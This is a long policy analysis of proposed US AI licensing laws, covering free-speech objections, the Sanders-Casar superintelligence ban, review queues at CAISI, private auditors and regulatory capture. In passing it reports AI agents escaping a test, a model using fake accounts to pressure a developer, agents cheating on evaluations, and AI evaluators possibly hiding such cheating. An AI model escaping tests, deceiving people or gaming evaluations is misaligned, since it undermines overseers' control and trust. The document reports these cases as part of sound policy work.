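The objection to licensing AI starts from the idea that software can be speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials wide discretion, set no firm time limit and did not provide for proper court review. The court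 later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did. The decision is therefore a warning to lawmakers but has no binding force.

If publishing code is speech, publishing a model's weights may be speech too. A hosted chatbot also produces text that people want to read, and banning the chatbot keeps that text from them. On this view, an official who can forbid a model's release has much the same power as a censor who can ban a book.

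One reply is that the government would be regulating what a model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted the program's function. The argument is stronger for weights than for Bernstein's code, since nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

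The reply works well for a model that breaks into computer networks by itself. It is less convincing when the danger is that a model will provide dangerous information, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, because the government would then be objecting to the information itself. Courts have occasionally accepted such objections. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar material.

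Lawmakers could also reduce the problem with good procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and must prove in court that the law does not protect the film. The court must then decide promptly.

Romney's bill would do badly on this test. It sets a time limit and requires reasons, but the developer has to start the appeal, which goes to another official. Someone who knowingly released a forbidden model could go to prison for up to 10 years. S. 2938 does not let officials refuse a model because of its test results, though its vague duty to "participate" is open to abuse. Warner's bill is the easiest to defend because the developer has to share its model but does not need anyone's approval. A version of the September proposal that made the government go to court first would come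 closest to *Freedman*.

A court might not apply *Freedman* if it saw model licensing as ordinary safety regulation, like aircraft approval. A narrow power to stop hosted models with dangerous abilities has a fair chance of surviving a court challenge. A general ban on publishing weights without permission would be much more likely to be struck down, because it looks most like the licensing of publications.

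### What a court could do about a refusal

S. 5616 does not mention court review of refusals, but courts could probably still review them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, people can usually challenge a federal agency's final decision in court unless Congress has ruled this out. The court considers whether the agency followed the law and had reasonable grounds, and does not normally test the product itself.

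A developer would find it hard to win in court on the science. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Predictions about a new AI model would fit that description. Officials might also rely on classified evidence that the company could not see. Judicial review would be more useful to a company that officials had singled out for political reasons or given no explanation.

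The length of a court case would also be an obstacle. If a case took 10 months and the block stayed in force, rivals might surpass the company's model before it won the right to sell it. The company would often do better to change the model or accept the government's conditions. But if a judge suspended the block at the start, the public might have the model for months before the court decided whether it was safe. A law could reduce both problems by setting a deadline for the court as well as for the agency.

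### What people would lose by waiting

Opponents also argue that delay deprives people of useful technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", according to Solender. Thune, who supported a bill, said it could address the most serious threats without weakening the United States in the AI race.

Users lose less than the full value of a new model during a short delay, because they can keep using the old one. Suppose a new model is worth $20 billion a year more to its users than the model it replaces. A delay of 21 days would cost them about $1.2 billion, 45 days about $2.5 billion and 95 days about $5.2 billion. A delay that prevented one very expensive disaster could make up for these losses. Warner's bill would also use some of the delay to let infrastructure operators look for weaknesses before attackers had the model.

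The loss would be more serious for some users. A patient may die during the months when a better model would have helped doctors, and a hospital may suffer an attack that the model could have prevented. Further refusals would add to these losses. Companies might also release their models abroad first, as American drug companies did after 1962. S. 5616 and S. 2938 would make this harder by defining release as any access outside the developer's custody.

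The most ambitious claims about lost benefits concern research, such as cures delayed for years by slower AI progress. These bills would cause little of that loss because they would barely slow research.

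## A Senate bill requiring permission before development

Under Romney's bill and the two that followed it, a company could still train any model and use it internally. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, or H.R. 10538 in the House) would instead halt work on advanced AI immediately and let companies resume only under the rules of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would ban some systems permanently. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the act on September 23, 2026.

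The sponsors' case rests largely on the break-ins of that summer. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped their test. It also quotes promises that Meta and OpenAI made in 2025 to stop developing systems they could not make safe, and a similar commitment that Anthropic made in 2023. Sanders and Casar say that none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its word, and they present the act as a way to enforce the promises.

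### A ban, a pause and three permissions

In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) explains that the permanent ban covers two kinds of system. The first outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and the second could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. No licence could authorize either kind, even if the developer had excellent proof that it was safe.

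The sponsors changed the first definition before they introduced the bill. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A model that equaled a competent professional at most desk work would have been illegal under that wording but might be legal under the new one. The bill's scope also depends heavily on whether "human" means an ordinary adult or the best expert in each field.

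The pause applies to "advanced" systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Romney's bill. Once the pause ends, a company would need permission at up to three points:

- a charter from the department, without which it could not build or sell advanced AI at all;
- a plan for each project, which it would have to submit before development;
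- final approval before it released the model to the public.

The charter resembles the company licence in Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework, and the last step is an ordinary check before release. The strength of the check before training depends on what the department may do about a plan it dislikes. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a duty to submit plans, which might only mean notifying the department. But a company would hesitate to go ahead over the objections of a department that controlled its charter.

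The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. To do this, its inspectors would need access to the data centers where companies train and run their models.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in Romney's bill. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

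### Would current models be legal?

Nearly every frontier model is "advanced" by this definition. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. By June 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, reaches the threshold in about three days. A company with 1,000 of these chips would need about nine and a half months. The pause would therefore stop the large developers completely but leave most universities and small companies alone. Casar stresses that the pause would not cover all AI, and speaks hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

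A separate part of the bill could affect models that already exist. It bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. They include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
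- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and the ban on deployment would include use inside a company.

Sanders and Casar said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If so, their bill would outlaw the leading models now on sale. Deception is at least as easy to find, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a developer during the British hacking exercise. A department could read the traits narrowly, for example by counting only deception that the model attempts without instructions. It would have less room to do this with AI research, because much of that research is programming and running experiments, which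 are abilities that companies sell.

The department could approve a company's plan, but the finished model would still be illegal if it showed a listed trait. The sponsors want developers to remove such traits under supervision. A developer might be able to remove knowledge of pathogens by filtering the training data. Removing a model's ability to help with AI research while keeping its ability to write software looks much harder. The department could end up licensing only models weaker than those of 2026, which would make the law a long-term ban on frontier development.

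The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, as Reason points out. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. Abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, so an engineer on a large training run would always take some risk of creating an illegal system. Approval of the plan would presumably be good evidence that the engineer had not been reckless, but fear of prosecution would probably still stop some projects the department was willing to allow.

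### How long the pause would last

According to Stan, the pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on how fast the government could build a regulator. Other agencies give an idea of the range:

| Agency | Months from legal basis to opening | Months to important rules | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (1970) | 4 | 5 | Adopted existing industry standards |
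| Environmental Protection Agency (1970) | 5 | 10, for air quality | Took staff from older agencies |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1974) | 3 | None needed at first | Inherited the AEC's staff and rules |
| Department of Homeland Security (2002) | 2 | None needed at first | Merged 22 existing bodies |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2010) | 12 | 30, for mortgages, in force after 42 | Built most of its staff and rules itself |

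The AI department would be most like the consumer bureau. CAISI could supply some testers, but there are no binding safety standards for the department to adopt. Federal agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and respond to public comments. In 2009, GAO found that the 16 federal rules it studied had taken about four years on average.

Congress could speed this up by setting a deadline. It gave the Environmental Protection Agency about four months to issue air quality standards, and the agency met the deadline. With a similar deadline and borrowed staff, an AI department might be ready in 10 months. Without them, 30 to 42 months seems more realistic, and lawsuits could add to that.

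Companies would then need charters and reviews of their plans. If Congress passed the act on July 1, 2027, and these steps took three months, frontier training could resume in August 2028 in the fast case and April 2031 in the slow one. A developer that produces a new generation of models every year would lose about one generation in the fast case and almost four in the slow one.

The pause would also change what each side wants from the regulator. Companies normally gain when an agency is slow to write rules, because they can carry on as before. Under this act they would lose money every month the pause lasted, so they would press Congress to fund the department well and press the department to finish quickly, even with weak rules. Some advocates of a slowdown would have the opposite incentive, because the pause might continue or start again if they sued and a court struck down the rules.

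A president would have a lot of influence over when the pause ended. One who wanted a long pause could leave the department's senior posts empty. President Trump would be more likely to appoint a secretary who declared a small department fully staffed and issued lenient rules within months. A legal minimum number of reviewers and a latest end date would make both kinds of manipulation harder.

Developers could continue their research in the meantime with runs below 10²⁵ operations. At the rate Salvador cites, better algorithms would make a run of the same size about 13 times as effective after 30 months. The ban on precursor traits could still catch a small model that became too capable, but only if someone tested it.

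### Supporters and critics

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, and Cappelletti (2026) quotes two of them in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and objects to "playing such games" with it. Speaking personally and not for Google DeepMind, where he works as a software engineer, Swante Scholz called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These statements show that some insiders are seriously worried, but they are weak evidence of how common that view is or of whether the bill would work.

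Some people who share the worry oppose the bill or decline to endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) rejects a permanent ban by one country. He was responding to the September 3 announcement, which used the broader "match or exceed" definition.

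Marcus's distinction is useful. A temporary pause gives researchers time to learn how to make strong models safe, and a licence lets society benefit if they succeed, but a permanent ban removes much of the reason to try. Supporters of the ban could answer that a later Congress can repeal any law, so "permanent" means that a company would have to persuade lawmakers, and not just a regulator, before it built a superintelligence. That is a reasonable demand for a decision that could affect everyone, but it is much less reasonable for the precursor traits, some of which are ordinary features of useful software.

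### Would China take the lead?

The main strategic objection is that China would keep developing AI while American companies waited. Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The strength of the objection depends on how far behind China is, how fast it could progress alone and how long the pause would last.

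China has much less computing power than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took two months at Colossus 2 would take more than two years at Horinger. Comparing single sites probably exaggerates the national gap, because a Chinese company can divide its work among several data centers or rent chips abroad. In a 2025 dataset that covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, Epoch AI found about 75% of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China.

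Chinese models are closer to American ones than these figures suggest. According to an Epoch AI analysis from early 2026, they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. Following takes fewer resources than leading, because a follower knows which methods work and can train its model on the leader's output. If American development stopped, Chinese companies could keep copying for a while, but would then have to find the next advances themselves with fewer chips. The lag is therefore a better guide to how soon China would catch up than to how quickly it would pull ahead.

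The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up with American ones. In the fast case, American companies would wait 13 months in all, and the two countries would be roughly even when training resumed. In the slow case, the wait would be 45 months, and Chinese companies would have almost three years of further progress, although at a slower rate than American companies would have made. A short pause therefore looks tolerable even without China's cooperation, but a long one would very likely give up the American lead.

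The bill does nothing to keep the pause as short as the American lead over China requires. It ties the end date to hiring and rulemaking in Washington, regardless of events in China. Lawmakers could instead let the pause lapse if a foreign model came within a stated distance of the best American one, but companies and officials would argue over how to measure that distance.

How much a Chinese lead would matter depends on what the main danger is. If it is that one country uses AI to dominate the other, falling behind would be a serious loss. But if superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it, as many of the bill's supporters fear, winning the race would do little good, and the priority would be to get China to stop as well.

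### Could American developers move abroad?

A company that wanted to avoid the pause would need chips, researchers and customers in another country. Chips would be the hardest to find. In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset, countries other than the United States and China had only about 10% of the computing capacity, and much of it was already in use. Large data centers usually take years to plan and build, but Elon Musk's xAI set up its first Memphis cluster in an old factory in 122 days in 2024. A developer with enough money might therefore move a large project within a year if the host country had spare electricity and the United States let the developer buy the chips.

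It is doubtful that permission would be granted. The bill would make it American policy to use export controls against the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world. The US government already controls sales of Nvidia's best chips to many countries, and sending a model's weights abroad can count as an export. In March, Sanders had introduced an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which was also meant to keep developers from avoiding the rules by moving abroad. It would have stopped construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed a safety law, and barred exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections.

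The American market would also give companies a reason not to move abroad. A company needs a charter to sell advanced AI as well as to build it, so a developer that moved to Abu Dhabi or London would still need the department's approval before selling to Americans. The ban on funding systems with precursor traits could cut it off from American investors, if courts applied the ban to investments abroad. Control over market access gives the department leverage, just as it does for drug regulators, but less over a company that can rely on revenue from earlier products for a year or two while it uses a new model for research.

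People can move more easily than data centers. Google DeepMind already has its headquarters in London, so Google could move projects there without founding a new company or asking many researchers to emigrate. If several countries competed to attract AI laboratories, a pause of three or four years would give them time to build the data centers. Relocation, like Chinese competition, is a modest risk in the fast case but a large one in the slow case.

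### Agreements with other countries

The sponsors propose an international ban on superintelligence to address both risks. The new department would work with the State Department on agreements to establish the ban, and the United States would coordinate its policies with allies. Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and that "we can do that again now".

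The precedent supports part of the plan. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles, with inspectors from each country visiting the other's bases, even though the two countries were rivals who distrusted each other. But the United States had begun deploying its own missiles in Europe four years earlier, and it offered to remove them only in exchange for Soviet cuts. The bill would halt American development before China had promised anything, which would leave American negotiators with less to offer, though they could still threaten to resume. An American pause would also answer the suspicion that talk of AI safety is a trick to hold China back.

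The timing looked favorable because China's president, Xi Jinping, was visiting Washington the week the bill appeared. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", a much smaller goal than a ban. Trump had told the United Nations a day earlier that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win overall. An administration with that view would be unlikely to pursue the agreements energetically, even if the law required it to try.

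### Prospects in the next Congress

Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then be in control, but they would still need Republican votes in the Senate and would have to avoid or override a veto by Trump. Some on the right might be open to parts of the bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon have already joined in opposing data centers.

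Casar now favors starting with a smaller bill. In an interview released on November 11, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and suggested that Republicans might support it. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. But Reason notes that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The skinny bill would therefore probably have to rely on the first precursor trait, the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

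A ban of that kind could slow development considerably without a department, a charter or a licence. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI use in research accounted for most of the acceleration. If AI use caused more than half of the increase, removing it would cut the current pace by at least a quarter. Adding a three-month approval to a 12-month cycle would cut the pace by less.

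The ban would be hard to enforce. A company's engineers use the same model to fix a billing system and to design a training run, and an outsider would have to read their work to tell which they were doing. Congress would also have to decide how much help counts as "greatly" accelerating research. If it left that decision to officials, they would need many of the same inspectors and technical staff as the department the skinny bill was meant to avoid creating.

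## How many models could a US regulator review?

Most of these proposals would need a government office with enough staff to examine frontier models. The obvious candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department body that already tests them. (The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) It could probably carry out about a dozen thorough reviews a year. In late 2026, a single company was releasing models faster than that.

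### What CAISI has to work with

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the center's total funding that year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, which probably explains why, in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the center's funding at $10 million a year.

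The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would cover at most 28 employees, with almost nothing left for computing or contractors. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has 93 positions for all its AI work.

CAISI is not growing either. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on September 30, none of the center's six teams was hiring. Employees must be US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. The center has also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House removed a new director after four days, and the replacement resigned within months. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

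The staff are better than one would guess from these numbers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They can also draw on secret knowledge elsewhere in government. CAISI leads a task force that includes the National Security Agency and the departments of Energy, War and Homeland Security, according to slides from March (NIST, 2026). Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

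By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since CAISI signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. The evaluations probably vary a lot in depth. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST expected that without more money it would publish only four reports on frontier models in 2027. That target is now in doubt because CAISI stopped publishing its results in June. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that someone had ordered CAISI to stop.

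Computing power could be another limit. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, and its method implies that about $6 million of that would be spent on computing. At $10 each, the three million one-hour tests needed to show a failure rate below one in a million would cost $30 million. Developers could run such tests on their own machines, but the regulator would then have to check that they had not tampered with the results.

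### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and a budget of roughly $80 to $90 million, which is eight times CAISI's appropriation. The Institute for Progress calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing AI as the UK does.

The difference seems to show in the results. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this is only weak evidence that it found less. Neither body can block a release.

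Since August 2026 the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the legal power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, fine the companies and order a model off the market. The Commission counted more than 125 staff at the office in 2025, but many work on other tasks, such as promoting AI in industry. In 2025 the office also sought contractors for about €9 million of work on evaluating the most serious risks.

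EU law does not require approval before a model is released, so a shortage of reviewers at the EU's AI Office does not delay new models. The office can concentrate on the few that worry it, while a US licensing agency would have to decide on every application.

### What one review takes

Published examples range from days to months. OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and more than 50 outside experts helped. CAISI's extra tests of GPT-5.6 took less than two weeks. METR's fairly light review of Anthropic's August risk report had three authors and appeared about two months after the report. (The reviewers may have spent much of that time on other work.)

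Budgets give a rough idea of what an evaluation costs. If CAISI spent $15 million a year on nothing but two evaluations a month, each would cost $625,000. NIST asked for an extra $16 million a year to publish four more reports in 2027 and seven more a year from 2029, which implies a much higher cost of $4 million per report at first and $2.3 million later. These figures overstate the cost of a single evaluation, because the money also pays for other work, such as research on testing methods.

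A licence would need a careful review, because a developer could challenge a refusal in court. If a review takes eight people six weeks, it uses about a year of one person's work and costs about $350,000, excluding computing. If half of CAISI's 28 possible employees worked only on reviews, they could finish about 14 a year. With $84 million a year, the center could employ about 185 people, and half of them could finish roughly 90 reviews a year.

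### Why waits grow faster than the workload

An agency that can complete 12 reviews a year may still have a queue even if it receives only six applications. Several may arrive in the same month, and a difficult one may take three months, during which the others have to wait.

The simplest mathematical model of this has one review team that takes applications in order. Applications arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year, and review times also vary randomly. If the team can complete an average of *μ* reviews a year when it is always busy, the average wait before a review starts is *λ*/(*μ*(*μ* − *λ*)) years. For a capacity of 12 reviews a year, this simplifies to *λ*/(12 − *λ*) months:

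| Applications a year | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1 month |
| 9 | 3 months |
| 10 | 5 months |
| 11 | 11 months |
| 12 or more | Keeps growing |

The review itself adds another month on average. The workload in the fourth row is less than twice that in the first, but the wait is 11 times as long. With six applications, the team is free half the time and soon catches up after a busy spell. With 11, it is free only a twelfth of the time, so it often still has a backlog when the next busy spell begins.

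Real waits would differ from these. If every review took exactly a month, the average waits would be half as long. If applications came in bursts, as they might when rivals rush to match each other's releases, the waits would be longer. The formula also gives a long-run average, which an agency this close to its limit would take decades to reach. With 11 applications a year and starting with no backlog, the average wait would be roughly three months after one year and six months after five.

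Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, a rate of about 30 a year. If all companies together submitted applications at that rate and the agency could review 12 models a year, the backlog would grow by 18 a year, and a developer who applied at the end of the first year would wait about 18 months. A release gate would then reduce the number of new models as well as delay each one.

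Developers would apply less often by combining several improvements into one release, and the regulator might accept a single application for a family of similar models. The number of applications would fall, but research would not slow by as much.

### Capacity as a way to control the pace

When an agency is working near capacity, a small change in staffing has a large effect on the wait for a review. If the agency receives 11 applications a year, raising its capacity from 12 reviews a year to 13 would cut the long-run average wait from 11 months to five. Lowering it to 11.5 would raise the wait to 23 months. Politicians could therefore slow or speed up AI releases through the agency's budget or a hiring freeze, without a vote on the licensing law.

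In 2026 most of the pressure was to expand CAISI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal year 2027. Roll Call (2026) reported that a House committee unanimously approved a bill authorizing $20 million a year through 2032. Congress would still have to provide that money separately. Officials could also add funding without Congress, since about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible, by the Institute for Progress's estimate.

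A regulator could also charge fees. The bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows, and let it charge fees to auditors and large developers, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Like the fees that drug companies pay the FDA, these fees could rise with the workload, so the agency would depend less on yearly decisions in Congress and more on the companies it regulates.

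If a regulator moved a quarter of the 11 applications to the front of the queue, those would wait just over a month on average, while the rest would wait more than 14 months. The regulator could give priority to safety repairs or to models for hospitals, but it could also favor the companies with the most effective lobbyists.

The default rule for applications the agency hasn't reached matters even more. Suppose the law automatically approves any application that nobody has started to review after three months. In the same model, this rule would approve about 17% of applications unread if the agency received 11 a year, and about 60% if it received 30. If the law refused these applications instead, the same percentages would be refused unread.

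To slow development deliberately, lawmakers could set a minimum waiting period, say what has to happen during it, and give the agency enough staff to do the work. Every developer would then know the length of the wait in advance. When delay comes from understaffing instead, its length depends on who else has applied, and a safety repair may wait as long as a dangerous new model. The slowdown can also end suddenly if a new Congress funds more reviewers.

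An overworked regulator is not a reliable way to slow AI, even in the short term, because it may approve models carelessly. Approving a model usually takes less work than writing a refusal that can survive an appeal. Reviewers who lack the time to run their own tests have to rely on the developer's. Companies losing money while they wait will also complain to politicians, who can shorten the queue by telling the agency to ask fewer questions.

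Politicians can also ignore a weak agency. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before Lutnick's order in June, but that its findings had little influence on the decision. Several advisers with access to the president had more influence. A larger budget would not have fixed this, because nobody was legally required to consider CAISI's findings.

### Third Way's case for mandatory review

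Mike Sexton of Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants to replace this arrangement with a law. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same for the most powerful AI models. Under his proposal, a developer could not release a model that failed its review.

The comparison with cars is weak because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the government mostly tests them afterwards. Sexton argues more convincingly that the government already has a veto in practice and uses it unpredictably. Sexton doubts, for example, that officials would have treated a similar OpenAI model the way they treated Fable. Developers can also leave a voluntary system whenever they like.

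Sexton proposes a review that continues during development and after release, gives defenders of critical infrastructure first access, uses classified information and publishes as much as possible. Decisions to block a model would have a time limit and be reversible where possible. Sexton says the aim is not to slow AI development.

Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could review the models. CAISI could handle secrets more easily, but Sexton worries that a government agency would be slow and that a president could misuse its power over releases. Private auditors might be faster and more independent of the White House, but they would depend on the companies that paid them. Sexton wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year under either option. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, has asked for the same amount.

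Under the assumptions above, $100 million would pay for roughly 110 reviews a year. That looks like enough for the companies at the frontier, if CAISI could hire about 220 qualified people. It would compete for them with AI companies that pay far more.

### Licensed auditors

The Great American AI Act draft would create the private auditors, known as independent verification organizations. CAISI would license them, and every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million would have to hire one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the first audit would be due within a year of the law's passage, with another every six months. Developers would have to show the auditors unredacted documents. CAISI could order an extra audit after a serious incident or a large change to a model.

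In July, the same two sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Under their FRONTIER Act, licensed auditors would assess only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough that the expected benefits of its models would outweigh the risk of catastrophe. Officials could raise the size thresholds but not lower them, which would limit the workload but also prevent officials from extending the rules to a smaller company with a dangerous model.

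Both bills would license auditors rather than models. The auditors would check each company on a schedule, so a company would get the same number of regular audits whether it released three models or 30. This would save a lot of capacity. But new models would not have to wait for an audit, so the bills would slow development very little.

Sexton explains that the FRONTIER Act would still let the government act in an emergency. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton objects that neither bill requires anyone to decide, before each release, whether it should go ahead.

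Congress could have auditing firms review the models. Suppose four firms could each review 12 models a year and split 30 annual applications equally. The average wait would be less than two months, whereas a single agency that could review only 12 models a year would fall further behind every year. But together the firms would need four times as many experts as the agency, and they would probably recruit some of them from CAISI.

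Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient firm. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by requiring officials to revoke an auditor's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. An auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The threat of revocation would make careless approval risky, but it might also lead auditors to list every weakness they could think of, which would make the serious ones harder to notice. The earlier draft would protect auditors from claims for losses caused by models they had audited, so fear of lawsuits from victims would not give them another reason to be careful.

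Officials would still have to check the auditors. The FRONTIER Act would give them 180 days to write the licensing rules, and they would then have to judge each auditor's independence and testing methods. With 28 people, CAISI might find this difficult too, but there would be far fewer auditors than models.

### Borrowed staff and AI evaluators

Companies could lend the regulator some of their experts. OpenAI's engineers helped CAISI during the GPT-5.6 tests, and Anthropic promised staff and computing power in its June agreement. These people know the models better than anyone in government, but they should not judge their employer's product or see a rival's secrets. The draft Great American AI Act would require both the temporary fellows and the head of the agency to certify that the fellows would not perform "inherently governmental functions". Under that rule, staff on loan could explain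 a model or build a test, but a government employee would have to decide on the licence.

Other agencies could also lend staff. The Institute for Progress considers such loans a useful stopgap but says they would not be enough even for a limited version of CAISI, which it estimates would cost $26 million a year.

AI could increase capacity much more. CAISI has used language models to generate thousands of realistic files for a simulated office system, where it tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent. It has also built a program that generates attacks on a model, keeps the most successful and varies them to find better ones. Evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a task properly, and another AI could do much of that reading.

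If these tools halved the average review time, the agency with 11 applications a year could complete 24 reviews a year instead of 12, and the average wait would fall from 11 months to about 13 days. Some work would speed up less. For example, testers have to recruit amateurs and watch them attempt laboratory work to learn whether a model helps them.

An AI evaluator could also share the weaknesses of the model it tests, particularly if the same company built both. CAISI has found that AI agents try to cheat on standard tests, and an evaluator that behaves similarly might not report cheating. The regulator could reduce this risk by using evaluators from several developers and having people recheck a random sample of their work. If people rechecked 10% of the transcripts and the evaluator had missed 20 serious problems, each in a separate transcript, the sample would have about an 88% chance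 of including at least one. If the evaluator had missed only one problem, the chance would be 10%.

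## Do established companies gain from licensing?

A regulator that borrows staff, computers and AI evaluators from the companies it licenses may come to serve those companies instead of the public. This is called regulatory capture. Critics have suspected AI companies of wanting it since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing at a Senate hearing in May 2023.

### OpenAI's record

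Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government might consider "licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of the most capable models. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence, Altman replied, "We've been calling for this," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He also agreed that an agency should be able to take a licence away. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months before the hearing and was ahead of its rivals, while IBM was not competing at the frontier.

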